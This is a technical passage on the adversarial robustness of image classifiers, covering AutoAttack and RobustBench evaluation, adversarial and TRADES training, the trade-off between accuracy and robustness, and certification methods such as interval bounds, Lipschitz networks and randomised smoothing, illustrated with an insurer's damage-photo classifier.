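Since 2018, researchers have made testing more uniform. A 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues asks testers to use several different attacks, including some designed for the defence, and to check that each search has run long enough. But Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that even papers which tried to follow it could overestimate robustness. PGD was partly to blame, because its results depend heavily on the step size and the loss. Their alternative, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

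1. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss. It starts with large steps and halves them when progress slows, then continues from the best point so far.
2. Auto-PGD with a loss based on raw scores, aimed in turn at the nine likeliest wrong categories.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error. It also targets nine wrong categories.
4. Square Attack, with 5,000 queries and no use of gradients.

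A photo counts as robust only if it survives all four. The loss in the second attack is a variant of the difference of logits ratio, where "logits" are the raw scores:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_{\text{right}} - z_{\text{best wrong}}}{z_{\text{highest}} - z_{\text{third highest}}}$$

Multiplying all raw scores by ten doesn't change the ratio, so very confident scores can't make its gradient vanish as they can with cross-entropy. But the formula needs at least three categories, so it doesn't work for a classifier with only the categories "minor" and "severe". Mahmood and colleagues solved this by dropping the denominator.

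Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, on 49 published models that used no randomness. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported for all but one model, and the difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them. The benefit of combining attacks was clearest for one network that classified 89.48% of altered images correctly under the first attack and none under the second.

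More recent results also depend on the attack. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) added a new component to a hardened network. It raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 9.5 percentage points under a 20-step PGD attack but by only 3.0 under AutoAttack, so testing with PGD alone would have overstated the gain under AutoAttack about threefold.

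RobustBench is a public benchmark that applies AutoAttack to many models under the same rules. An altered image may differ from the original by at most 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and by at most 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photos. Croce and colleagues run the test themselves instead of relying on the developers' figures. They exclude models that have generally zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimisation loop for each input, because standard attacks often fail on these models even when they are not robust. If an outside researcher finds a stronger attack on a listed model, the leaderboard also shows the lower result.

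The results for one model show why outside attacks are still necessary. Its developers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, but AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5%. Square Attack had done much better than the gradient-based attacks, which is one of the five symptoms. Croce and colleagues therefore ran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, and robust accuracy fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient-based attacks.

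AutoAttack was still RobustBench's default in 2025, according to Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) used it on 1,024 images per model. AutoAttack's results are also upper bounds on robustness. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) let a program choose which attacks to combine and how long to run each one. The resulting combinations improved on the best known evaluation for 29 of 45 leading defences from RobustBench.

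### Attacks designed for the defence

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. A new defence often changes something that standard attacks rely on, such as the gradient, so a standard attack may fail only because it is unsuited to that defence. A real attacker who understood this would change the attack, and testers need to do the same.

Developers don't always test their own defences thoroughly. Croce and colleagues cite Tramèr and colleagues, who broke many defences that the developers had already tested with adaptive attacks. Developers have less to publish if they find a successful attack, which weakens their incentive to look for one. It is also harder to show that a defence is robust, which requires ruling out every successful attack, than to refute the claim by finding one.

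Adaptive testing remains manual work. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, found no single procedure that handles gradient masking across ordinary classifiers, randomised models, models that combine several kinds of input, and agents. It also describes recent tests of defences that clean photos with an image-generating model. The testers' software miscalculated the gradient through the cleaning step, so the attacks were weaker than they should have been.

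Suppose the insurer starts rounding the colours in each photo before classification. Its testers should keep the rounding when they calculate the answer and skip it when they calculate the gradient. They should also attack the classifier's raw scores, try many starting points, run a query-based attack and transfer examples from a copy without the rounding. They can check the attack by increasing the budget, and if robust accuracy never reaches zero, the attack needs more work. They should report robust accuracy as the share of photos classified correctly under every attack within the original budget.

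An adaptive attack also has to account for changes to the input before it reaches the model. Mahmood and colleagues printed altered images of blank bubbles and scanned them again. With a budget of 16/255, one small neural network misread all the digital images but none of the printed and scanned ones, while a linear classifier misread all of them in both forms. The attack did not account for the printer's noise or the noise removal after scanning. An attacker who included both in the search might lower the small network's perfect score on the printed and scanned images, so that score is only an upper bound on its robustness.

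## Training a model to resist altered inputs, and what it costs in accuracy

Adversarial training puts an attack inside the training process. It looks for parameters that make the loss small on the most harmful versions of the training photos that the budget allows:

$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\phi,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here 𝔼 is the average over photos x with labels y. The inner maximum is the attack from the previous section, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues wrote the problem in this form in 2017. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) describes adversarial training as arguably the most successful defence in practice.

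### One step of adversarial training

In each training step, the computer runs an attack such as PGD on every photo in a batch while holding the model's parameters fixed. It then holds the altered photos fixed and adjusts the parameters to reduce the photos' average loss, calculated with the original labels. The altered photos had the highest loss the attack could find for the old parameters, so the next step needs a new attack.

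The linear classifier from the previous section shows what such a step does. Its raw score is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and the budget is 0.03. Suppose a photo of severe damage has a raw score of 1.5, a photo of minor damage has −1.5, and one pixel with a weight of +0.01 has the value 0.5 in both. This pixel doesn't help distinguish the two photos. Ordinary training on the pair leaves its weight unchanged, because the severe photo would raise the weight by exactly as much as the minor photo would lower it.

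The attack lowers the pixel to 0.47 in the severe photo and raises it to 0.53 in the minor one. The final scores become 0.18 and 0.82, so each is wrong by 0.82. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient for the weight is now 0.82 × (0.53 − 0.47) / 2, or about 0.025. At a learning rate of 0.01, the weight falls from 0.01 to about 0.00975. In this symmetrical example, adversarial training shrinks the weight of any pixel whose value differs between the two photos by less than 0.06, twice the budget, so the classifier stops relying on evidence that an attacker could reverse.

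A ten-step attack needs ten gradient calculations per photo and the parameter update needs another, so training takes about eleven times as much computation as usual. *Generalist++* (2025) gives this as the reason researchers rarely use adversarial training on large collections such as ImageNet, and its own ImageNet experiments cut the attack from ten steps to three. Attacks that need less computation can produce weaker defences. In the ImageNet results that Croce and colleagues publish, a ResNet-50 network trained with a fast one-step method has a clean accuracy of 55.6% and a robust accuracy of 26.2%. An adversarially trained network of the same design from another group reaches 62.6% and 29.2%.

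### The TRADES loss

In the insurer's invented test, the classifier misjudged 60 of 2,000 severe photos before the attack, and the attack flipped another 140. The 10% error under attack therefore consists of 3% ordinary error and 7% from photos too close to the decision boundary, the border in the space of possible photos where the classifier's answer changes. A 2019 paper, *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, used this split to design TRADES, a loss with a separate term for each part:

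$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(f(x),\,y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} D\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

f(x) stands for the probabilities the classifier gives each category. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The first term penalises wrong answers on unaltered photos. The second penalises answers that an attacker can shift, whether or not those answers are right, so it needs no labels. The trade-off weight β sets how much the second term counts.

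Suppose one set of parameters gives a severe photo a score of 0.90, which falls to 0.80 under attack, while a second set gives it 0.80, which falls to 0.78. The ordinary losses are 0.105 and 0.223, and the divergences are 0.037 and 0.001. Training minimizes the total of the ordinary loss and β times the divergence. With β = 1, the totals are 0.142 and 0.224, so the first set, which is more accurate, has the lower total. With β = 6, a common setting, the totals are 0.326 and 0.230, so the second set, which is more stable, has the lower total.

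RobustBench lists a TRADES network with 84.9% clean accuracy and 53.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues' network, which has the same design, reaches 87.1% and 44.0%. TRADES thus appears to lose two points of clean accuracy and gain nine points of robust accuracy, but part of that gain may come from other training choices. Hanneke and Shaeiri describe robust overfitting, in which further adversarial training keeps lowering the loss on altered training photos while results on altered test photos get worse. The 2020 paper that drew attention to this problem used ordinary adversarial training but stopped it early. Its network on RobustBench reaches 85.3% and 53.4%, about the same as the TRADES network, but is larger.

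### Larger networks and more images

RobustBench's CIFAR-10 results show the gains from larger networks and more training images. All results below use an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. WideResNet is a common network design, and the two numbers after its name give its depth and relative width.

| Network | Images added to the 50,000 training photos | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 100 million synthetic | 87.35% | 58.50% |
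| WideResNet-28-10 | 100 million synthetic | 87.50% | 63.38% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million synthetic | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | Real photos | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic, newer generator | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The first three networks come from the same paper and used the same number of synthetic images. Replacing WideResNet-28-10 with WideResNet-70-16 added 2.7 percentage points of robust accuracy. Computation per photo grows roughly in proportion to the depth and the square of the width, so the larger network needed six or seven times as much computation.

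Extra images raised the robust accuracy of WideResNet-70-16 by 9 to 14 points, although the training methods also differed. Image quality can matter more than quantity, since 50 million images from a newer generator gave better results than 100 million from an older one. But one pass through 300 million images with a ten-step attack needs 3.3 billion gradient calculations, compared with 50,000 for an ordinary pass through the original photos. These images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so the same training with full-sized photos would need far more computation.

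The best network in the table comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). According to Zimmerli and colleagues' summary of that work, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises with network and dataset size but levels off near 90%. One reason is that some altered images no longer show their original subject clearly, so people misread them too. A budget of 8/255 is evidently large enough to change the correct label of some very small images.

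Larger models and more training data also help against visible changes such as coloured masks, blur and artistic styles. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 models, mostly without adversarial training. Attack success fell by about 3 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training data and by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size. The larger models also tended to have more training data, so these trends do not fully separate the two effects. A large ordinary model may therefore handle masks or blur better, but that does not protect it against small changes optimised to cause errors. The ordinary networks that RobustBench lists for comparison have a robust accuracy of 0%.

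### How much accuracy hardened models give up

Papers on robust models usually report clean and robust accuracy but not how an ordinary model would have done. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) supplies that comparison for 186 models from RobustBench, matching 184 of them to an ordinary network of the same or a similar design.

| Test and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean gap in clean accuracy to an ordinary network of similar design |
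|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories. For many CIFAR models, Bunzel could find only a related design, not an exact match. Among exact matches, the accuracy gap is 7.9 points for CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ budget and 14.0 for CIFAR-100.

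The ImageNet row needs a correction. Croce and colleagues' list contains 29 hardened models and one ordinary ResNet-50, which has a robust accuracy of 0%. Bunzel's mean clean accuracy matches the list only if it includes the ResNet-50. Without that network, the means are about 73.0% clean and 48% robust, and the gap is about 8.8 points. Bunzel found only two cases in which a "robust" model was more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. The ResNet-50 explains one of them. In the other, he compared the model with a related design because he had no exact match.

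These gaps reflect more than the accuracy lost to adversarial training. The ordinary results come from different papers with different training methods, and about a quarter of the hardened CIFAR-10 models under the ℓ∞ budget used additional data. The size of the gap also depends on the baseline. The WideResNet-28-10 with the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 92.2%, which is 3.8 points below Bunzel's figure for an ordinary network of that design but only 2.6 points below the one RobustBench lists.

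Bunzel's most robust CIFAR-10 model has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28% when tested with AutoAttack alone. It is the WideResNet-94-16 from the earlier table with MeanSparse added, which filters small variations out of the network's internal values. It ranks second on RobustBench because its robust accuracy falls to 73.10% under an attack that replaces the filter with a simpler step when calculating gradients. The unfiltered network scores 73.71%, so the filter doesn't help on the strongest published tests. MeanSparse's robust accuracy on ImageNet is also lower than Bunzel's figure, at 58.9% instead of 62.1%. The best ImageNet model in the list from Croce and colleagues reaches 78.6% clean and 59.7% robust accuracy.

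The newest models on RobustBench date from 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed the unfiltered WideResNet-94-16 as first on CIFAR-10 in June 2026, though stronger models may exist outside the leaderboard.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose the insurer's results matched Bunzel's CIFAR-10 averages, every attack fooled the ordinary classifier and all errors cost the same. The hardened classifier would then give 7.6 fewer correct answers per hundred unaltered photos and 53.4 more per hundred attacked photos. It would give more correct answers overall only if attackers altered more than about 12% of photos. The threshold is about 7% when comparing the best hardened CIFAR-10 model with the best ordinary one. In practice, a successful attack probably costs the insurer more than an unnecessary review, which lowers the threshold.

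### Why accuracy and robustness can conflict

In 2018, Tsipras and colleagues constructed a simple problem in which no classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy. For example, a classifier might have to label damage to cars as severe or minor. Each car has one strong feature, such as whether the bumper hangs off, which is coded as +1 or −1 and matches the label in 95% of cases. Each car also has 10,000 weak features, such as faint differences in shading. Every weak feature is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +0.03 for severe damage or −0.03 for minor damage.

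A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01. Its sign gives the right label in about 99.9% of cases, so a classifier that maximises clean accuracy will use it. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can lower every weak feature of a severely damaged car by 0.06. Their average then centres on −0.03, as it does for minor damage, and the classifier is right in only about 0.1% of cases. The budget is too small to turn the strong feature from +1 into −1, so a classifier that uses only that feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

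No combination of features avoids this trade-off. After the attack, a severely damaged car with a hanging bumper looks exactly like a car with minor damage and a hanging bumper, so a classifier has to give both the same answer. Hanging bumpers occur in 95% of severe cases but only 5% of minor ones, so each percentage point of clean error allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy. A classifier with a clean accuracy of 99% can therefore have a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

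Accuracy and robustness conflict here because the allowed change to the input is large enough to erase the difference between the classes in thousands of useful features. They need not conflict when the evidence is stronger or the allowed change is smaller. Preetum Nakkiran proposed another cause, that a classifier may be too simple to be both accurate and robust.

### How much a flexible classifier has to lose

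Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, studied classifiers that can draw a boundary of any shape between two categories. They compared the ordinary boundary, which minimises errors on unaltered inputs, with the robust boundary, which minimises errors when an attacker can move each input by up to ε. Under conditions on how the data is distributed, the distance between the regions these boundaries enclose is at most a constant times √ε, or a constant times ε if the ordinary boundary is smooth. Cutting ε to a hundredth therefore cuts this upper limit to a tenth in general, and to a hundredth in the smooth case. The √ε arises at sharp corners, which the robust boundary rounds off because they give an attacker a lot of boundary to push inputs across.

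This does not contradict the two-feature example, because the constants depend on the data and the budget there was larger than the typical weak signal. The result also limits how far the boundary moves, not how many photos lie between the two boundaries. When a model learns from examples, the theorem requires an enormous number of them. With ten numbers per input and a budget of 0.1, it requires more than about 10¹⁵ examples, and a photo contains many thousands of numbers.

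The speed of learning can also create a conflict between accuracy on unaltered inputs and resistance to altered ones. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) analyses how quickly the error can fall as the training set grows. Suppose damage is slightly more likely to be severe than minor within a narrow range of dent depths, and slightly less likely on both sides of it. A classifier that marks this range as severe makes slightly fewer errors on unaltered cases than one that marks it as minor, but it has two more boundaries across which an attacker can push inputs.

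For attacks of intermediate size, Zhang and colleagues proved that a classifier whose ordinary error falls as fast as possible cannot also reduce its error under attack as fast as possible. These rates apply to the hardest problems in the class they studied. In one of their cases, with n training examples and an attack budget of 1/√n, the best possible excess error under attack shrinks like n^(−3/8). If the classifier must also learn ordinary classification at the best rate, the excess shrinks only like n^(−1/3). With a million examples, these rates give excess errors of about 0.6% and 1.0%, ignoring constant factors. Both errors approach zero, and the ratio between them grows so slowly that it reaches ten only at 10²⁴ examples. In this case, the conflict between the two rates is far too small to explain the gaps that Bunzel measured.

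Hanneke and Shaeiri proved that, for any class of classifiers, robust learning needs the same number of examples in the worst case as ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. This holds only if the learner can return a classifier from outside the class. Adversarial training that must choose a classifier from the class can fail even when the class contains a perfectly robust one.

Their solution runs adversarial training on many random subsets of the examples, each containing about half of them, and combines the resulting classifiers by vote. The exact version uses every possible subset, which requires about 10¹⁵ classifiers for only 50 examples. The guarantee is also relative to the best robust classifier in the original class, so it is weak if none of them is robust. Still, the result means that the large amount of data needed in practice may be due to current training methods or particular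 kinds of data, not to a general law.

### Are adversarial examples inevitable?

According to some theorems, every classifier must have adversarial examples if its inputs contain enough numbers. In these theorems, a photo of n numbers between 0 and 1 is a point in an n-dimensional cube. Suppose a classifier separates photos with average brightness above 0.5 from those below. As n grows, the average brightness of a random point gets closer to 0.5, and its typical ℓ2 distance to the boundary stays at about 0.29. The typical distance between two random points keeps growing and is about 41 for n = 10,000. Almost every point is therefore much closer to the boundary than to most other points. The same is true for any region that fills about half of the cube, however complicated its shape.

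Shafahi and colleagues turned this into a bound, which Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, reproduce in corrected form. If a classifier assigns less than half of the cube to a class, the probability that a photo from that class is misclassified, or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of ε, is at least

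$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

Here U is the class's highest density anywhere in the cube. If the class is spread evenly, U is 1, and for ε = 1 the probability is at least 99.3%. In a colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels, ε = 1 allows a typical change of only two-thirds of a brightness step in each colour value. Another theorem assumes that an image generator produces the photos smoothly from random numbers, and yet another assumes that the data is spread out and the classifier already makes some errors.

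Real photos are spread unevenly across the cube, where nearly every point looks like coloured static. If photos of severe damage occupy only a tiny part of it, U is very large and the bound falls below zero, so it is useless. Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier can exist only if the data are concentrated in a small volume in this way. This concentration is sufficient if the classes are also far enough apart.

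Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volumes of image classes in collections of vegetable seeds, food and AI-generated pictures. On average, a class of seed photos at 96 by 96 pixels fitted into a box of volume about e^(−80,000), far too small for the bound to apply. To get this estimate, they had to generate tens of thousands of flipped, cropped and filtered variants per class, so the exact figure is uncertain. The estimate also does not show whether the classes are far enough apart.

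They nevertheless found in experiments that larger photos are easier to attack. They trained 192 networks on versions of the same photos from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels and measured how much change was needed to fool each network on 90% of the photos. On the seed photos, the required change fell most steeply for an adversarially trained network called EfficientNet, from about 6.6 to 1.2 brightness steps per number. High dimension therefore matters in practice, even though the inevitability theorems do not cover these photos. The researchers could not tell whether the data or the design of the networks causes the effect.

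### Changes outside the trained budget

Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst change within the budget, so it does not directly train the network to handle changes outside that budget. It may even make the network less accurate on them. Croce and colleagues tested an ordinary network and three adversarially trained ones on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while the adversarially trained ones classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly.

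One explanation for the loss of accuracy on foggy images is that adversarial training teaches the network to rely more on broad differences in brightness, because attacks within a small ℓ∞ budget often alter fine detail. Fog leaves some fine detail visible but washes out those broad differences. Adversarial training improves average accuracy across all the types of corruption in the same collection, which hides the loss on fog.

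Training on visible changes has similar limits. Zimmerli and colleagues trained networks further on photos partly covered by semi-transparent geometric masks. The networks became more robust to masks with new shapes but not to masks in new colours. An insurer that trains its classifier on photos with black and white stickers should therefore also test it on photos with red ones.

Developers can train a network against several kinds of change at once and measure the result by union accuracy, the share of photos that the network gets right under every kind of attack in the test. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, *Generalist++* raised union accuracy on ImageNet by 0.95 percentage points and accuracy on unaltered photos from 68.46% to 68.70%. Both gains are small, and the gain in union accuracy applies only to the kinds of change that the researchers chose in advance.

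## Proving that small changes cannot alter an answer

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated budget can change a given answer. It rules out every attack within that budget, including those not yet invented, whereas a failed attack shows only that one search found nothing. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and for which it also has a certificate. It gives a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, while attacks give only an upper bound. In the insurer's hypothetical test, the classifier withstood both attacks on 1,740 of 2,000 severe photos. If certificates cover 1,100 of those, worst-case accuracy is between 55% and 87%, depending on how many of the other 640 photos an untried attack could change.

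A certificate proves that an answer is stable but not that it is correct, a point Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking*, their review of one family of methods. If the classifier rates a wrecked car as minor damage and the photo has a certificate, every sufficiently similar photo gets the same wrong answer. A photo that a fraudster has already altered can also have a certificate, and the insurer then learns only that an alteration smaller than the budget cannot have caused the answer.

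Checking every permitted change exactly is too slow in general, so practical methods calculate a cautious bound. They sometimes fail to certify a stable answer, but a correct method never certifies an unstable one.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation replaces every number in the photo with a range and works out which ranges can result at each layer of the network. If the inputs to a layer have midpoints c and can move by up to r in either direction, the outputs have

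$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where W stands for the layer's weights, b for its constants and |W| for the weights without their minus signs. Many networks then apply a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0. The method applies ReLU to both ends of each range.

Suppose a tiny classifier takes two pixels with values 0.5 and 0.4 as input. Its only layer calculates their difference and sum and applies ReLU to both. The raw score is the sum minus the difference minus 0.5, and a positive score means severe damage.

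| Quantity | Value for this photo | Range with a budget of 0.05 | Range with a budget of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 0.5 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Second pixel | 0.4 | 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Difference | 0.1 | 0 to 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.3 |
| Difference after ReLU | 0.1 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.3 |
| Sum (ReLU has no effect) | 0.9 | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.7 to 1.1 |
| Raw score | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 | −0.1 to 0.6 |

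With a budget of 0.05, the score cannot fall below 0.1, so the answer "severe" has a certificate. With a budget of 0.1, the range includes negative scores, so the method gives no certificate. The answer is still stable, because the lowest score any permitted change can produce is 0.1. The method fails to certify it because it combines the smallest possible sum, which requires the first pixel to be 0.4, with the largest possible difference, which requires the same pixel to be 0.6. In a deep network, such errors build up from layer to layer.

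Exact verifiers split the problem into smaller cases, an approach called branch and bound. If the range of the first pixel is cut into four equal slices, the method finds a lowest score of 0.05 in each slice, which is enough for a certificate. But the number of cases can grow exponentially with the network's size. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, note that hard cases often remain infeasible with a reasonable amount of computation.

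Developers can also use certified training, which trains the network so that loose bounds are good enough. It uses the loss for the worst scores in the calculated ranges, which may overestimate the true worst case but never underestimate it, as the loss in adversarial training can. Surprisingly, interval bounds give better results in training than more precise ones. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites an explanation from earlier work that tighter bounds make the loss jump as the parameters change, so it is harder to minimise.

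The best current methods mix both kinds of loss. One of them minimises

$$\alpha\,L_{\text{interval}} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}}$$

where a larger α gives more certificates, usually at the expense of clean accuracy. Melis and colleagues replaced the attack term with a teacher. Their network learns to give altered photos the same probabilities that an adversarially trained network gives the originals. This produced up to 5.40 percentage points more certified accuracy than copying the teacher's internal values.

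Kaulen and colleagues doubt that the field has advanced as much as its papers suggest. Most papers report a single setting for each method, so a new method can look better because its developers tuned it more carefully or chose a different balance between the two accuracies. When the researchers tuned every method automatically across the whole range of balances, many older methods did better than their papers had reported. Recent progress then looked smaller, especially for larger budgets. Networks from certified training also remain far less accurate than ordinary networks on unaltered photos.

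### Lipschitz networks

The second method limits how fast a network's scores can change as its input changes. The weighted-sum classifier from the earlier sections has 10,000 weights of +0.01 or −0.01. If someone alters a photo by an ℓ2 distance d, the raw score changes by at most d × √(10,000 × 0.01²), which equals d. The classifier's answer for a photo with a raw score of 1.5 therefore cannot change under any alteration smaller than 1.5. This bound is exact, because moving each of the photo's 10,000 numbers by 0.015 in the direction that lowers the score covers an ℓ2 distance of 1.5 and brings the score to zero.

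A function whose output never changes by more than L times the change in its input is called Lipschitz, and L is its Lipschitz constant. For a network with one score per category, the margin M is the highest score minus the second highest. To change the answer, an attacker must close this gap. The shortest way is to lower the top score by M/2 and raise the runner-up by M/2, which moves the list of scores by an ℓ2 distance of √((M/2)² + (M/2)²) = M/√2. The photo has to move by at least that distance divided by L, so the answer has a certificate for every change smaller than

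$$R = \frac{M}{L\sqrt{2}}$$

With scores of 0.8 and 0.1 and L = 1, the radius R is about 0.49. Computing it requires running the network only once.

Most ordinary networks also have a Lipschitz constant, but the easily calculated bound on it, the product of the constants of all layers, is far too large to be useful. If each of 20 layers can at most double a change, the product is about a million, and even a margin of 10 yields a radius of only 0.000007. A large margin is also not evidence of robustness. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 photo on which an ordinary network has a margin of 10.2, but a change within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07 eliminates that margin. A network built with L = 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same photo.

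Developers therefore build networks from layers that cannot enlarge a change. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses orthogonal matrices, which rotate or mirror a vector (a list of numbers) without altering its length. To combine information from neighbouring parts of the photo, the network shifts some of its values one position horizontally or vertically. In earlier designs, keeping the matrices orthogonal took up much of the computing time. LipNeXt makes each training step approximately a small rotation and corrects the accumulated error once per pass through the data. This allowed Hu and colleagues to train networks with up to two billion parameters. One pass through ImageNet with the largest network takes the equivalent of 17.8 minutes on a machine with eight high-end graphics processors.

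On CIFAR-10, a LipNeXt network trained with additional synthetic images has a clean accuracy of 92.7%. Its certified accuracy is 81.7% for an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or 0.14, and 55.8% for 108/255, or 0.42. These are good results for proofs, but well below the accuracy measured by running attacks. The 20 hardened CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's comparison have a mean robust accuracy of 76.4%, even for the larger ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Some of the gap may be due to undiscovered attacks and some to conservative proofs.

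For ImageNet, which is harder, Hu and colleagues trained separate LipNeXt networks for two radii. At a radius of 1, clean accuracy is 41.0% and certified accuracy is 22.4%, compared with a certified accuracy of 14.2% for the best earlier Lipschitz network they list. At 36/255, clean accuracy is 57.0% and certified accuracy is 41.2%. An earlier network reached a certified accuracy of 40.7% at that radius but, unlike LipNeXt, needed synthetic images.

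More training images help here, as they do in adversarial training. Brau and colleagues cite results in which doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about five points of certified accuracy. The method does not yet extend to most language models. They rely on attention, in which the input helps determine the weights that multiply it, so the rate at which the output can change has no fixed limit. Brau and colleagues know of no attention-based network with certified radii comparable to those of other image networks. For text, researchers have certified simpler classifiers against a limited number of edits, but such proofs do not work for the insurer's agent.

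### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier because it uses only the classifier's answers. The computer makes many copies of the photo and adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy. The classifier labels all the copies, and the most common label becomes the answer. The certificate applies to this voting procedure, so the insurer would have to use the vote in daily operation, not the original classifier alone.

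Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, describe the standard calculation. A small set of copies identifies the likely winner. A second, much larger set measures its share of the vote, and a statistical formula turns that share into a cautious lower bound p. Suppose 9,090 of 10,000 noisy copies come out as "severe". If the insurer accepts a 0.1% risk that the bound is wrong, p is about 0.90. If p is 0.5 or less, the procedure gives no answer. Otherwise the certified ℓ2 radius is

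$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal distribution below which a share p of the values lies. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.90 gives R = 0.5 × 1.28 ≈ 0.64, and p = 0.99 gives R = 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16.

The formula follows from a Lipschitz bound. Moving the photo slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies slightly, so the new cloud mostly overlaps the old one and the vote cannot change abruptly. Φ⁻¹ of the winner's true share changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance the photo moves, however erratic the original classifier is. The winner can lose only when its share drops to 0.5, where Φ⁻¹ is 0. For Φ⁻¹ of the share to fall from Φ⁻¹(p) to 0, the photo has to move by at least σΦ⁻¹(p).

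Extra copies soon add little to the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, p is only about 0.9993 and the radius is 1.60. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius is 1.91. More noise increases the radius for a given p, but it also hides details, so the vote becomes closer and less accurate. The classifier usually needs training on noisy photos to work on them at all.

### What happens in larger photos

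The radius of 0.64 limits the ℓ2 distance, whereas the insurer's robustness claim limits the change to each number. If an attacker changes all n numbers by the same amount e, the ℓ2 distance is e√n. An ℓ2 radius R therefore guarantees protection against changes of up to R/√n per number. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 numbers, this is 0.64/55.4, or about 2.9/255. For a 224-by-224-pixel photo with 150,528 numbers, it is 0.64/388, or about 0.4/255, which is less than half a brightness step.

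The insurer's claim allows an attacker to change every number by 4 steps, which is an ℓ2 distance of about 6.1. With p = 0.99, smoothing would need σ ≈ 2.6 to cover this, so the typical noise would be more than two and a half times the difference between black and white. A large photo tolerates more noise than a small one because neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information, but it could hardly tolerate this much.

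The same arithmetic applies to Lipschitz networks. In a photo of this size, LipNeXt's smaller radius of 36/255 covers a change of 36 steps to a single number, or of one step to each of 1,296 of the 150,528 numbers. Interval bounds usually need no conversion because researchers calculate them directly for ℓ∞ budgets.

### Accuracy, cost and kind of guarantee

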